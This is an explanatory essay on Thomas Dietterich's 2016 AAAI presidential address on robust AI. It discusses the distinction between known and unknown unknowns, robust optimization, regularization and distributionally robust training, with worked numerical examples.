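# Dietterich's 2016 AAAI presidential address on robust artificial intelligence: its proposals and their record

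## What the address argued and what it proposed

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* surveys ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act safely when their models of the world are incomplete. Thomas Dietterich, an American computer scientist, gave it as a lecture in February 2016 and published it as an article in the autumn of 2017. He collects eight ideas that AI researchers were already pursuing. Four deal with known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a system's model represents, and four with unknown unknowns, the aspects that the model leaves out.

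Dietterich received his doctorate from Stanford in 1984 and joined the faculty of Oregon State University a year later. He works in machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of the handwritten rules that much of earlier AI relied on. He edited the journal *Machine Learning* from 1992 to 1998 and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, from 2014 to 2016. Much of his applied work is in ecology, and he drew one of his best examples from a project on stream insects.

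Dietterich gave his presidential address in Phoenix, Arizona, on 14 February 2016 (*Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich*), and the recording lasts 52 minutes (*30th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Phoenix 2016*, 2017). Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the 1955 Dartmouth proposal that gave AI its name, had died a few weeks before. Dietterich paid tribute to him and borrowed the title of his essay *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, adding the word "robust". As Minsky liked to do, he contrasted a typical computer program, which almost any error paralyses, with a person, who usually has several ways to do a thing.

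The printed version, Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is not a transcript of the address, since it covers later events. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol a month after the Phoenix meeting, and the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals in 2017. The article is therefore a reliable guide to what Dietterich thought by 2017, but a slightly less reliable record of what he said in Phoenix. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a keynote given that May, falls between the address and the article. Its slides contain the same threats and the same eight ideas in a different order, with a few blunter phrasings.

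### The uses that worried him

Dietterich's argument starts from AI's recent successes. Google's speech recognizer got 23 percent of words wrong in 2013 and 8 percent in 2015. On ImageNet, a test in which a program must identify the object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, the best program's top five guesses missed the right answer 28.2 percent of the time in 2010 and 6.7 percent in 2014. Most products built on these advances, such as voice assistants and recommendation engines, operate where an error does little harm. Dietterich worried that the same advances were encouraging companies and governments to use AI where an error could kill people or wreck a market, and that the technology was not yet robust enough for those uses.

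He named five such uses:

- Self-driving cars could save many lives that human error now costs. But computer vision sometimes makes mistakes that no human would make, and he asked how many of those society would tolerate.
- Surgical robots were moving from steadying a surgeon's hand to performing parts of an operation almost alone, among them laser eye procedures, knee surgery and the stitching of soft tissue.
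- Automated stock trading runs much faster than human trading, so nobody can check each trade and step in.
- On the power grid, AI could balance wind and solar power against steadier sources and respond to equipment failures before they spread into blackouts. Its mistakes would be correspondingly large.
- Autonomous weapons, unlike the other four, have harm as their purpose, and a single flaw copied across a whole robot force could be devastating.

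Dietterich pointed to damage already done only in trading, where automated systems had sometimes magnified market swings. His other cases rest on what could go wrong. His position on autonomous weapons went beyond what the engineering required. He opposed using them on the battlefield until someone could give strong guarantees for the human and the robot together, and he thought a treaty banning them was the safer course.

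### Five threats, of which he takes up two

A system in one of these settings has to withstand five kinds of problem. Its human operators make errors, and in surgery or on the battlefield human and machine act as a joint agent, so the operator's error is the system's error. Its goals may be misspecified. Dietterich's example is a passenger who orders a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that followed the order literally could break laws, hit pedestrians and kill the passenger. Attackers may break into the system, and Dietterich complained that universities study computer security separately from AI. The system's model of the world may contain false statements, and it leaves some things out entirely.

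Dietterich calls all five problems important but sets the first three aside. He cares most about the fifth because it would remain even if engineers solved the other four. That reason is fair, but the choice makes the address less useful to readers who come to it from AI safety. Misspecified goals, which he describes as a particularly serious form of human error, became one of the central problems of alignment research, and none of his eight ideas addresses them directly.

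### Some terms from machine learning

Scientists judge the health of a freshwater stream partly by the insects that live in it, but identifying each specimen is slow and takes expertise. Dietterich's group at Oregon State therefore built a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Its inputs were photographs of specimens, and its categories were 54 groups of insects.

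The training data are the examples from which the classifier learns: pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ the correct name. A loss function $L(\hat{y}, y)$ is a number for how bad it is to answer $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, though a designer can charge more for the mistakes that matter more. Training is a search through a family of candidate functions $h$ for the one with the smallest total loss on the examples,

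$$\min_{h} \sum_i L(h(x_i), y_i).$$

A flexible enough function can achieve a low total loss on the training data by memorizing the answers, so researchers hold back some examples, the test data, and measure the loss on those.

The insect classifier did well on its test data, but the test photographs, like the training photographs, showed only insects from the 54 groups, so the score did not measure how it would handle anything else. The research group then considered using it on real samples. A net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other insects, and the classifier would have labeled each of them as one of the 54 groups. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. The guarantees of learning theory hold only when the two come from the same probability distribution, a condition Dietterich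 writes as $P_{train} = P_{test}$.

### Why no system will have a complete model

Dietterich argues that any list, however long, will leave something out, so adding leaves and twigs would not have made the group's list complete. He argues both that a complete model is impossible and that it would be undesirable even if it were possible.

To argue for impossibility, he cites two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. A car engine will start if there is enough fuel, the battery has enough charge, each component works and there is no potato in the tail pipe, a condition few people would think to list. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. Starting the engine moves the car's owner closer to work, but in a closed garage it also fills the air with exhaust.

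Both problems come from a tradition in which programmers listed the conditions by hand. A learned model contains no such list but has the same difficulty. If no car in the training data had a blocked tail pipe, the model cannot learn from the data that a blocked pipe matters.

The second argument uses a rule of thumb from learning theory,

$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}.$$

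By this rule, a model twice as complex needs twice the data to keep the same error rate. A model of every aspect of the world would be so complex that fitting it would take an enormous amount of data. Dietterich put the consequence more bluntly in the keynote slides, writing that when data are scarce, "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!"

I would not lean on the rule as hard as that.

The neural networks behind the ImageNet results had more parameters than training images and still predicted well, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of the complexity that the rule refers to. The first argument is enough by itself to support the conclusion that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. Chess programs are an exception, because the rules fully describe the game's world, but none of the five worrying uses resembles chess.

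### The trouble with the optimum

Much of AI consists of stating an objective and searching for whatever scores best on it. Dietterich grants that a stated objective makes clear what counts as a solution and lets researchers prove guarantees, but he objects that this approach assumes the objective is right. He adds that the optimum often lies at the edge of the feasible region (the set of options that the constraints allow), where the model is most likely to be wrong.

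For example, suppose a planner wants to load as many crates as possible onto a truck that can carry 1,000 kilograms, and each crate weighs 20 kilograms in its model. The optimal plan is 50 crates, because each extra crate improves the score until the truck reaches its limit. That plan leaves no slack. If the crates really weigh 21 kilograms, 50 of them weigh 1,050 kilograms and overload the truck. A plan of 45 crates would score lower in the model, but its actual load of 945 kilograms would be within the limit.

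Dietterich asserts without argument that models are most often wrong at the edge. The example does not depend on that claim. Even if errors are equally common everywhere, a small error can break a plan at the limit but not a plan with some slack.

Machine learning's version of the problem is overfitting. The function that fits the training data best has often also fitted chance patterns in that data, and so does badly on new data. Dietterich wrote in his slides, "You can't overfit if you don't optimize".

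Dietterich looked to biology for a different approach and drew a few lessons from natural selection, which favors organisms that survive a complicated and uncertain environment, whatever the quality of their internal models. Species maintain diverse populations, so a threat that kills some individuals spares others. Individuals also have redundant parts and processes. Many organisms have more than one metabolic pathway to a critical molecule, and people have two copies of most genes. Organisms also disperse, which protects a species against a local drought, fire, landslide or disease.

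The analogy between biology and AI is loose. Dietterich writes that evolution does not optimize an objective, then says in the next sentence that one can view it as optimizing robustness. He ends the passage by asking whether biology has lessons for AI, and he answers only in part with the list of ideas that follows. Diversity and redundancy return in the seventh idea, but dispersal has no obvious counterpart. In the first four ideas, he keeps the optimization framework he has just criticized and tries to make it safer.

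### The eight ideas

The first four are for known unknowns:

1. Robust optimization: choose the plan that does best against an imagined adversary who may alter the problem's numbers within a fixed budget.
2. Regularization: penalize a learned model for complexity, so that it does not memorize its training data.
3. Risk-sensitive objectives: give weight to the worst outcomes instead of maximizing the average over all of them.
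4. Robust inference: draw conclusions that allow for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

The other four are for unknown unknowns:

5. Detecting model failures: notice that the model does not fit the situation before acting on it.
6. Causal models: learn what causes what, because causal relations carry over to new settings better than correlations do.
7. Portfolios: keep several methods for one task, so that one can succeed where another fails.
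8. Expanding the model: give the system more knowledge, and keep testing what it has.

The eighth idea is in some tension with the advice to keep models simple. Dietterich answers that a model of everything is impossible, but that existing systems "have a model of almost nothing", so there is plenty of room to expand them. He also warns that each addition may introduce an error, which inference can then spread.

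He presents the list as an inventory of the field's ideas, calls it incomplete, and thanks more than thirty colleagues for suggestions. His own research appears mainly under the fifth idea. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, recommended $200,000 for his project on anomaly detection and explanation. Dietterich acknowledges a grant from the institute in the printed address.

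The address's eight proposals do not include competence models, a system's own estimates of how well it will perform on a given input or task, which became prominent in Dietterich's later work. The nearest thing in the printed address is a rule that has the insect classifier abstain when its confidence is low, and he reports that the rule worked badly. In an interview with Neumann (2019), he called competence modelling the most interesting project he was working on, and explained that machine learning could give accurate predictions in aggregate but struggled to quantify the uncertainty of any single one.

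## The distinction between known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich words the distinction between known and unknown unknowns in three slightly different ways. In the abstract of the printed address, he defines known unknowns as "those uncertain aspects of the world about which the computer can reason explicitly" and unknown unknowns as "those aspects of the world that are not captured by the system's models". He describes known unknowns in the introduction as the aspects of the world for which "we have models", and in the summary as the uncertainty that AI systems represent explicitly. In all three versions, unknown unknowns are the unmodelled aspects.

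The wording matters for a case like the truck-loading planner, whose model gives every crate a weight of 20 kilograms. The weight is a known unknown under the introduction's wording, because the designers have a model of it, but not under the abstract's, because the planner stores it as one fixed number and cannot reason about uncertainty in it. It is not an unknown unknown either, since the model includes it. The model's statement of the weight is false, and Dietterich lists such errors as a separate threat. He offers his methods for known unknowns as protection against them, so the introduction's wording is closer to how he uses the term.

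### Three periods of AI

Dietterich uses the same terms to divide the history of AI into periods. From 1958 to 1984, the period of the known knowns, researchers wrote programs that proved theorems, played checkers and chess, or planned how to stack toy blocks. The rules in these domains were complete, and the program had all the relevant information. A chess program can still miss the best move, but only because it has not searched far enough, and with more computing it would find the move.

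The period of the known unknowns began around 1980, when researchers took on problems such as medical diagnosis. Symptoms and laboratory tests are evidence about a disease that nobody observes directly, so more computing cannot make a diagnosis certain. Judea Pearl and his colleagues developed practical ways to handle this uncertainty with probability theory. The programmer chooses the uncertain variables and defines a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values. The program then updates the probabilities as observations come in. *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of Dietterich's grant, gives a similar history and adds that a program can combine these probabilities with a value for each outcome to choose the action with the best expected result.

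Dietterich believed that AI had entered a third period, the period of unknown unknowns, in which systems must act safely even though their models leave things out. He dated the period of known unknowns "from 1980 to the present", so the new problem adds to the old one.

A small calculation shows why better probabilities do not solve the new problem. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, a conference talk that revisits the address, mentions COVID in chest X-rays as a novelty. Suppose a program from 2019 considers only two explanations for a patient's X-ray, bacterial pneumonia with a prior probability of 0.7 and influenza with 0.3. The X-ray has a pattern that appears in 1 of 1,000 bacterial cases and 1 of 100 influenza cases. Bayes' rule gives

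$$P(\text{influenza} \mid \text{pattern}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.01}{0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.003}{0.0037} \approx 0.81.$$

The patient has COVID, which is not on the program's list of diseases, and the program reports influenza with 81 percent confidence. The arithmetic is correct, but Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed diseases, even when they all fit badly.

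### Horvitz's open world and Knight's uncertainty

Horvitz (2008), an earlier AAAI president, set the goal in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* of creating agents that prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation". Dietterich's terms separate these three kinds of incompleteness. Incomplete sensing leaves known unknowns, such as the hidden disease. Incomplete reasoning is the chess program's difficulty, which Dietterich assigns to the period of the known knowns. Only incomplete representation produces unknown unknowns. In the 2024 talk, Dietterich himself contrasted Horvitz's open world, a complex one that requires sensing, learning and reasoning together, with his own, which contains unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours.

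Dietterich's distinction divides cases differently from Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, though readers who know some economics may confuse the two. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where the distribution is unknown, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. For example, a publisher bringing out a strange first novel faces uncertainty because it can list the possible outcomes, from a flop to a bestseller, but nobody can measure their probabilities. These outcomes are known unknowns in Dietterich's sense, since an AI system could represent them with a range of values or a set of probability distributions.

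After listing five ways in which people differ in handling uncertainty, Knight comes closer to unknown unknowns by adding a sixth factor for completeness: occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. This is still narrower than Dietterich's idea, because twigs are unknown unknowns for the insect classifier even though everybody expects them in a stream.

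### The rival usage: confident mistakes

Other machine-learning researchers use "unknown unknown" for a mistake that a model makes with high confidence. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost used it this way in their 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*, which quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary who made the phrase famous. They considered a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 pages contain any. About 20 pages in 20,000 would be hateful, and a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time on both hateful and harmless pages would miss one of them. Inspectors would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it.

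The usual shortcut for finding a classifier's errors is to inspect the pages on which it has low confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call the errors there known unknowns and point out that the shortcut directs inspectors away from errors made with high confidence. So they paid workers up to 50 cents for each page they found that the classifier had misclassified, and paid more when the classifier was more confident. In the hate-speech test, the classifier was wrong on 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9 percent of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. Across that test and a similar one on adult content, about a quarter of the errors that workers found were severe, meaning that the model was fully confident that an objectionable page was harmless.

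In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues (2016) adopted the same definition and automated the search. In their example, a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

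Lakkaraju and colleagues count the white dog as an unknown unknown because the model was confident and wrong. On the plainest reading of Dietterich's definition, it is a known unknown, because "cat" and "dog" are both possible answers and the model assigned probabilities to them, though bad ones. Someone could object that a model that goes by colour alone has left out noses and whiskers, which would make the dog an unknown unknown after all. That objection is hard to settle because nobody can tell what a neural network has left out just by reading it, the way they could with a handwritten list of conditions.

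The usages also disagree in the opposite direction. If the insect classifier labels a twig as a stonefly with 30 percent confidence, Lakkaraju and colleagues would count the error as a known unknown, but Dietterich would count the twig as an unknown unknown because the classifier has no category for it.

The confidence-based usage continued in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) and Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021). It is easy to apply because it requires only the right answer and the model's confidence. It also picks out the errors most likely to go unnoticed. In Google Research's example, people verify a photo-labelling system's uncertain cat labels but not its confident ones. But this usage doesn't identify the cause of an error, so an engineer still wouldn't know whether to add a category for twigs or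 collect pictures of white dogs.

### Four regions instead of two

In the 2024 talk, Dietterich redrew the open world as four regions, each inside the next:

- The task is the problem space that the system needs in order to do its job.
- The modelled universe is everything that the system's categories and features can represent.
- The known universe is everything that the designer knows about.
- The possible universe adds whatever else might turn up, presumably without limit.

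The 2016 address counted everything outside the modelled universe as an unknown unknown. The new drawing splits these into things that the designer knows about but the system cannot represent, and things that the designer does not know about either. This is an improvement because most of the examples in the address are omissions that somebody knew about. The potato in the tail pipe is an old joke in the field. Dietterich puts the number of freshwater insect species at about 1,200 in the United States and 76,000 worldwide, so his group knew that its 54 categories were a small selection. He says that in such narrow systems the modelled universe is no larger than the task, because deep learning learns only the features needed to separate the classes in its training data.

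His example of a novelty for automated cars is the Onewheel, an electric board with a single fat wheel in the middle, on which the rider stands sideways. If engineers design a car's vision system before the board exists, Onewheels belong only to the possible universe. When the board goes on sale and the engineers read about it, it enters the known universe, but their knowledge alone doesn't make the car safer. It enters the modelled universe when they retrain the system with features that distinguish a rider from a pedestrian.

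Until then the car may well classify the rider as a pedestrian and predict a walking speed of 5 kilometres an hour. If the rider is travelling at 25, the car predicts that the rider will move 2.8 metres in the next two seconds, but the actual distance is 13.9 metres. Creighton (2018), in an article on Dietterich's work, asks whether a self-driving car should speed up or slow down when it encounters a novel object. That question would not arise for this car, because it has not identified the rider as novel.

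The Onewheel does not fit the drawing perfectly. Dietterich places the task inside the modelled universe, but a car that drives where people ride Onewheels needs to handle them, whether or not its designers have heard of them. The drawing therefore shows the task as the designers specified it, which may leave out objects the car needs to handle. The word "represent" is also ambiguous. Dietterich expects that a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, would have features good enough to separate a Onewheel from every familiar object while still having no category for it. Whether the Onewheel is inside the modelled universe then depends on whether representing an object requires a category for it or only features that distinguish it.

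### A value outside its stated range

Suppose the designers of the truck planner follow Dietterich's advice and replace the fixed weight with a range of 19 to 21 kilograms, the kind of uncertainty set that robust optimization uses. The planner calculates the load using the maximum weight and allows 47 crates, which weigh at most 987 kilograms. Then a new supplier sends crates of 23 kilograms, and 47 of them weigh 1,081 kilograms, which exceeds the truck's limit of 1,000.

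The weight was a known unknown under all of Dietterich's wordings, but the planner still had no protection against its true value. The four regions do not settle how to classify this case, because a numerical variable can represent 23 even though the planner's range excludes it. It seems better to apply the distinction to individual possibilities than to whole aspects of the world. Weights between 19 and 21 kilograms are then known unknowns, and weights outside that range are unknown unknowns.

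However, the distinction is sharp only because the range has fixed limits. If the designers instead use a bell curve centred on 20 kilograms with a standard deviation of half a kilogram, the model allows for crates of 23 kilograms or more, with a probability of about one in a billion. A planner that ignores such small probabilities is no better prepared than before. In a probabilistic model, then, the difference between known and unknown unknowns is partly one of degree. The white dog is a similar case, because the model includes the possibility but treats it as extremely unlikely.

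### Whether a defence must assume something

The four ideas for unknown unknowns face a harder objection. It is unclear how anyone could defend against something the model leaves out without first assuming something about it. In practice, researchers do make such assumptions. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their search relies on confident errors clustering in certain parts of the data, as the white dogs do, and on the available features distinguishing the clusters. Without such features, they write, no learning algorithm would beat blind search. Dietterich's own proposals also rely on assumptions. Causal models help in a new setting only if the causal variables are the same there, and a portfolio of methods helps only if some methods work where others fail.

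The best reply is that a defence can watch for the model's failure without describing what will cause it. Dietterich gives the example of NavLab, a self-driving van from the early 1990s. Its neural network computed a steering angle from the camera image and, as a second output, tried to reproduce the image itself. The size of the difference between the image $x$ and the reproduction $\hat{x}$,

$$A(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert,$$

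serves as an anomaly score, a number for how unlike the training data an input is. A poor reproduction suggests that the steering angle is untrustworthy too, and nobody has to list in advance the scenes that might produce one. The X-ray program could have raised a similar alarm. The denominator in its calculation, 0.0037, is the total probability that the model gave to the pattern. If X-rays of the two listed diseases usually score far higher, so low a number is a sign that neither disease fits, and Bayes' rule discards that sign when it divides by it.

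Dietterich has kept to this approach. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he lists the things to detect in an open world: anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions a system was designed for.

The reply makes no assumptions about the cause of a failure, but it still assumes that the failure will show up in a quantity the designers chose to monitor. The 2024 talk includes a case where this assumption fails. A pedestrian sees an automated car coming and jumps out of its way. The car must stay at least two metres from any pedestrian, and according to its own measurements it did, so it registers no problem. To count the event as a near miss, the car would have to work out where the pedestrian would have been without the jump.

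## Robust optimization and regularization

The truck planner uses a simple form of robust optimization when it assumes that every crate weighs 21 kilograms, the top of its range, as if an adversary had picked the weights. Dietterich lists this idea first because the adversary connects all four of his defences against known unknowns. He explains it with a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen.

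### A linear program with an adversary

Suppose a workshop makes two products in amounts $x$ and $y$. A unit of either earns 3 and takes one hour of work, and the workshop has 10 hours:

$$\max\; 3x + 3y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 10,\quad x, y \ge 0.$$

Any plan that fills the 10 hours earns 30, whether the workshop makes one product or a mixture. Now suppose that a unit of either product may take up to 1.2 hours. The workshop has to choose its plan before it learns the true times, and the plan has to fit into 10 hours whatever those times are. In the worst case both products take 1.2 hours, the constraint becomes $1.2x + 1.2y \le 10$, and the best plan earns 25.

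That plan assumes that every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount and in the same direction, which is believable for two products but much less so for 50. Dietterich warns that such an adversary can create "a devastatingly bad worst case", and that the resulting plans are often very poor. He proposes a perturbation budget $B$ that limits the total change the adversary may make, citing a 2006 paper by Bertsimas and Thiele.

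Let the budget be 0.2 hours. The adversary does the most damage by spending all of it on whichever product the workshop makes more of, so the plan must satisfy

$$x + y + 0.2\,\max(x, y) \le 10.$$

A workshop that makes only one product gains nothing from the budget, because it still has to allow 1.2 hours a unit, and it earns 25. If it makes equal amounts of both, the constraint is $2.2x \le 10$, which gives $x = y = 4.55$ and earnings of 27.3. The budget therefore creates a reason to make a mixture, which the original problem lacked. The advantage grows with the number of products, and ten in equal amounts would earn 29.4 under the same budget. An adversary without a budget would still hold the workshop to 25.

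The new problem is no harder to solve, because replacing $\max(x,y)$ with a variable $t$, and requiring $t \ge x$ and $t \ge y$, turns it back into a linear program. Dietterich reports that this works whenever the uncertainty regions are convex and have linear boundaries. He also suggests solving the problem for several values of $B$ to see how much each degree of caution lowers the best achievable result. In the workshop the best earnings are $60/(2+B)$, which is 28.6 for a budget of 0.1, 26.1 for 0.3 and 25 for 0.4, which is enough for the adversary to raise both times to the limit.

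As with the truck planner and its 23-kilogram crates, the guarantee holds only within the limits that the designers set. If both products take 1.2 hours, the plan for a budget of 0.2 needs 10.9 hours and does not fit. A robust optimum, like the ordinary optimum that Dietterich distrusted, lies at an edge, in this case the limit of what the adversary may do. This edge is safer, but how much safer depends on the designers' choice of $B$, which the mathematics does not determine.

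### Regularization as protection against moved data

Dietterich's second idea adds a penalty for complexity to the training objective:

$$\min_h \sum_i L(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert.$$

The term $\lVert h \rVert$ measures the complexity of the function $h$. Dietterich's example is the sum of the squares of the function's coefficients. When $\lambda$ is 0, training only fits the data. As $\lambda$ grows, the coefficients shrink, and in the limit they all become 0. Designers usually try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that works best on held-out examples.

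The penalty seems to have nothing to do with an adversary. But a function with large coefficients can change quickly when its input changes a little, and Dietterich notes that one intuitive sign of overfitting is a loss that rises sharply when somebody nudges the training examples. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, made the connection exact for one kind of classifier. A linear support vector machine computes $w \cdot x + b$ and answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign. Its hinge loss, $\max(1 - y(w \cdot x + b),\, 0)$, is 0 for a point that lies on the correct side with room to spare, and otherwise rises in a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that two training problems have the same solution. One is training against an adversary who may move the data points by a total distance $c$:

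$$\min_{w,b}\; \max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le c}\; \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\big).$$

The other has no adversary, only a penalty:

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\lVert w \rVert + \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b),\, 0\big).$$

This holds because moving a point by a distance $d$ changes $w \cdot x$ by at most $d\lVert w \rVert$, so moving points by a total distance of $c$ adds at most $c\lVert w \rVert$ to the loss. The adversary can reach that maximum by moving one point that the classifier already gets wrong the whole distance in the worst direction. For example, if $\lVert w \rVert$ is 5 and the adversary may move the points by 0.1 in total, it can raise the loss by at most 0.5, however many points there are.

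The theorem has conditions that Dietterich's account leaves out. The adversary needs a misclassified point to push, so the training data must be non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every point right. For example, a classifier with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ correctly separates two points on a line at 3 and $-3$, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. An adversary with a budget of 1 can move the first point to 2, where its loss is still 0, but the penalty is 1. On separable data, then, the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage. Xu and colleagues note that the data are always separable for some popular non-linear support vector machines, which map the data into a space with so many dimensions that a plane can separate any training set.

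The theorem also uses the norm $\lVert w \rVert$, not its square. Dietterich gives the sum of squares as his example of a complexity measure and then says that $\lambda$ equals the adversary's budget, but these two statements are inconsistent. Training with a squared penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ does give the same classifier as training against some adversary, but setting the slopes of the two penalties equal shows that this adversary's budget is $2\lambda\lVert w \rVert$, which depends on the trained classifier. In a heading in his keynote slides, Dietterich writes more carefully that regularization "can be" equivalent to robust optimization.

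These slips barely affect his point about linear support vector machines. They matter more for anyone extending the result to neural networks, which are nonlinear and often fit every training example.

Xu and colleagues suggest that designers who can roughly estimate the noise in their data can set $c$, the budget that corresponds to $\lambda$, to the expected total disturbance instead of searching for it by trial. Designers can also change the shape of the penalty. The usual one treats noise as equally large in every direction, which is a poor assumption if, for example, one instrument is much less accurate than the others.

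### Adversarial training

In the theorem, the adversary shares one budget among all the training points. If the adversary could move each of $m$ points by the full distance $c$, the penalty could grow to $mc\lVert w \rVert$, which Xu and colleagues consider far too cautious for ordinary noise. That assumption is more reasonable for a deliberate attack, because someone who can alter one photograph can usually alter them all. Neural network image classifiers are vulnerable to such attacks, since a change too small for a person to notice can change their output.

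Adversarial training therefore gives every example its own limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_h \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(h(x_i + \delta_i), y_i).$$

For a linear support vector machine, the inner maximum has a simple formula, which adds $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$ to the expression inside the hinge loss. A neural network has no such formula. Engineers instead search for a damaging change to each image, usually by following the slope of the loss for a few steps, and then update the network on the altered images. The search may miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is safe, even within $\varepsilon$. Protection against these tiny changes also does not guarantee protection against fog or a rotated camera, which alter many pixels by large amounts.

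### Adversaries who change the mix of examples

An adversary can also leave each example alone and change how common it is. A hospital's patients may be older than those in the training data, for instance, though each patient resembles someone in it. Distributionally robust optimization trains for the worst distribution $Q$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_h\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(h(x), y)\big].$$

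A natural choice for $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all distributions within some distance of the training data. In one common version, the adversary reweights the training examples, keeping the average weight at 1 and staying within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equality. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that this version has almost no benefit for classification.

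A numerical example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose classifier A gets 10 of 100 examples wrong, classifier B gets 20 wrong, and the adversary may at most double the weight of any example. The adversary doubles the weight of the errors, so A's error rate rises to 20 percent and B's to 40, and A still has the lower rate. When every error counts the same, the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one, so both measures rank classifiers identically until the worst case reaches 100 percent.

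In practice, engineers train with a smooth loss that penalizes some errors more than others. Hu and colleagues showed that robust training with such a loss amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled examples.

They attributed the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. They proposed that the designer sort the examples into groups and let the adversary change only the size of each group. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, making each class a group, and measured the error rate before and after an adversary changed the class proportions. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3 percent, which the adversary raised to 30.4. Robust training without groups had almost the same two rates, 15.4 and 30.4, while robust training with groups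 had rates of 18.7 and 19.1. Grouping did not help on the satimage dataset, where it raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2 to 32.2 percent and left the worst-case rate at about 39.5.

### Worst-group error in neural networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the grouped version to large neural networks. They trained each network to minimize the loss on whichever group was currently worst:

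$$\min_h\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[L(h(x), y)\big].$$

One of their three datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well by using the background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA's training set contains 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a network can often predict "contradiction" from words such as "never".

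With ordinary training, the Waterbirds network classified 97.3 percent of test images correctly overall but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. Training for the worst group, with the usual settings, raised that group's accuracy to 76.9 percent. It made no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 percent, and very little on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to 0 in every group, and an adversary who could only change the size of the groups could barely raise it.

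Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds they made the penalty on squared coefficients 10,000 times stronger than usual, and accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.6 percent. On CelebA they made it 1,000 times stronger, and worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 percent. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping the training early raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7 percent.

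Under ordinary training, without the adversary, the same strong penalty reduced accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0 to 21.3 percent. So the support vector machine theorem is a poor guide here. The penalty and the adversary are equivalent in that theorem, but they have different effects in these networks. The penalty forces the network to make some errors in training, and the adversary keeps those errors from being concentrated in the smallest group.

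Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which was to show the network examples from every group equally often. They tuned each method separately and obtained these accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Equal sampling: average / worst group | Worst-group training: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
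| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

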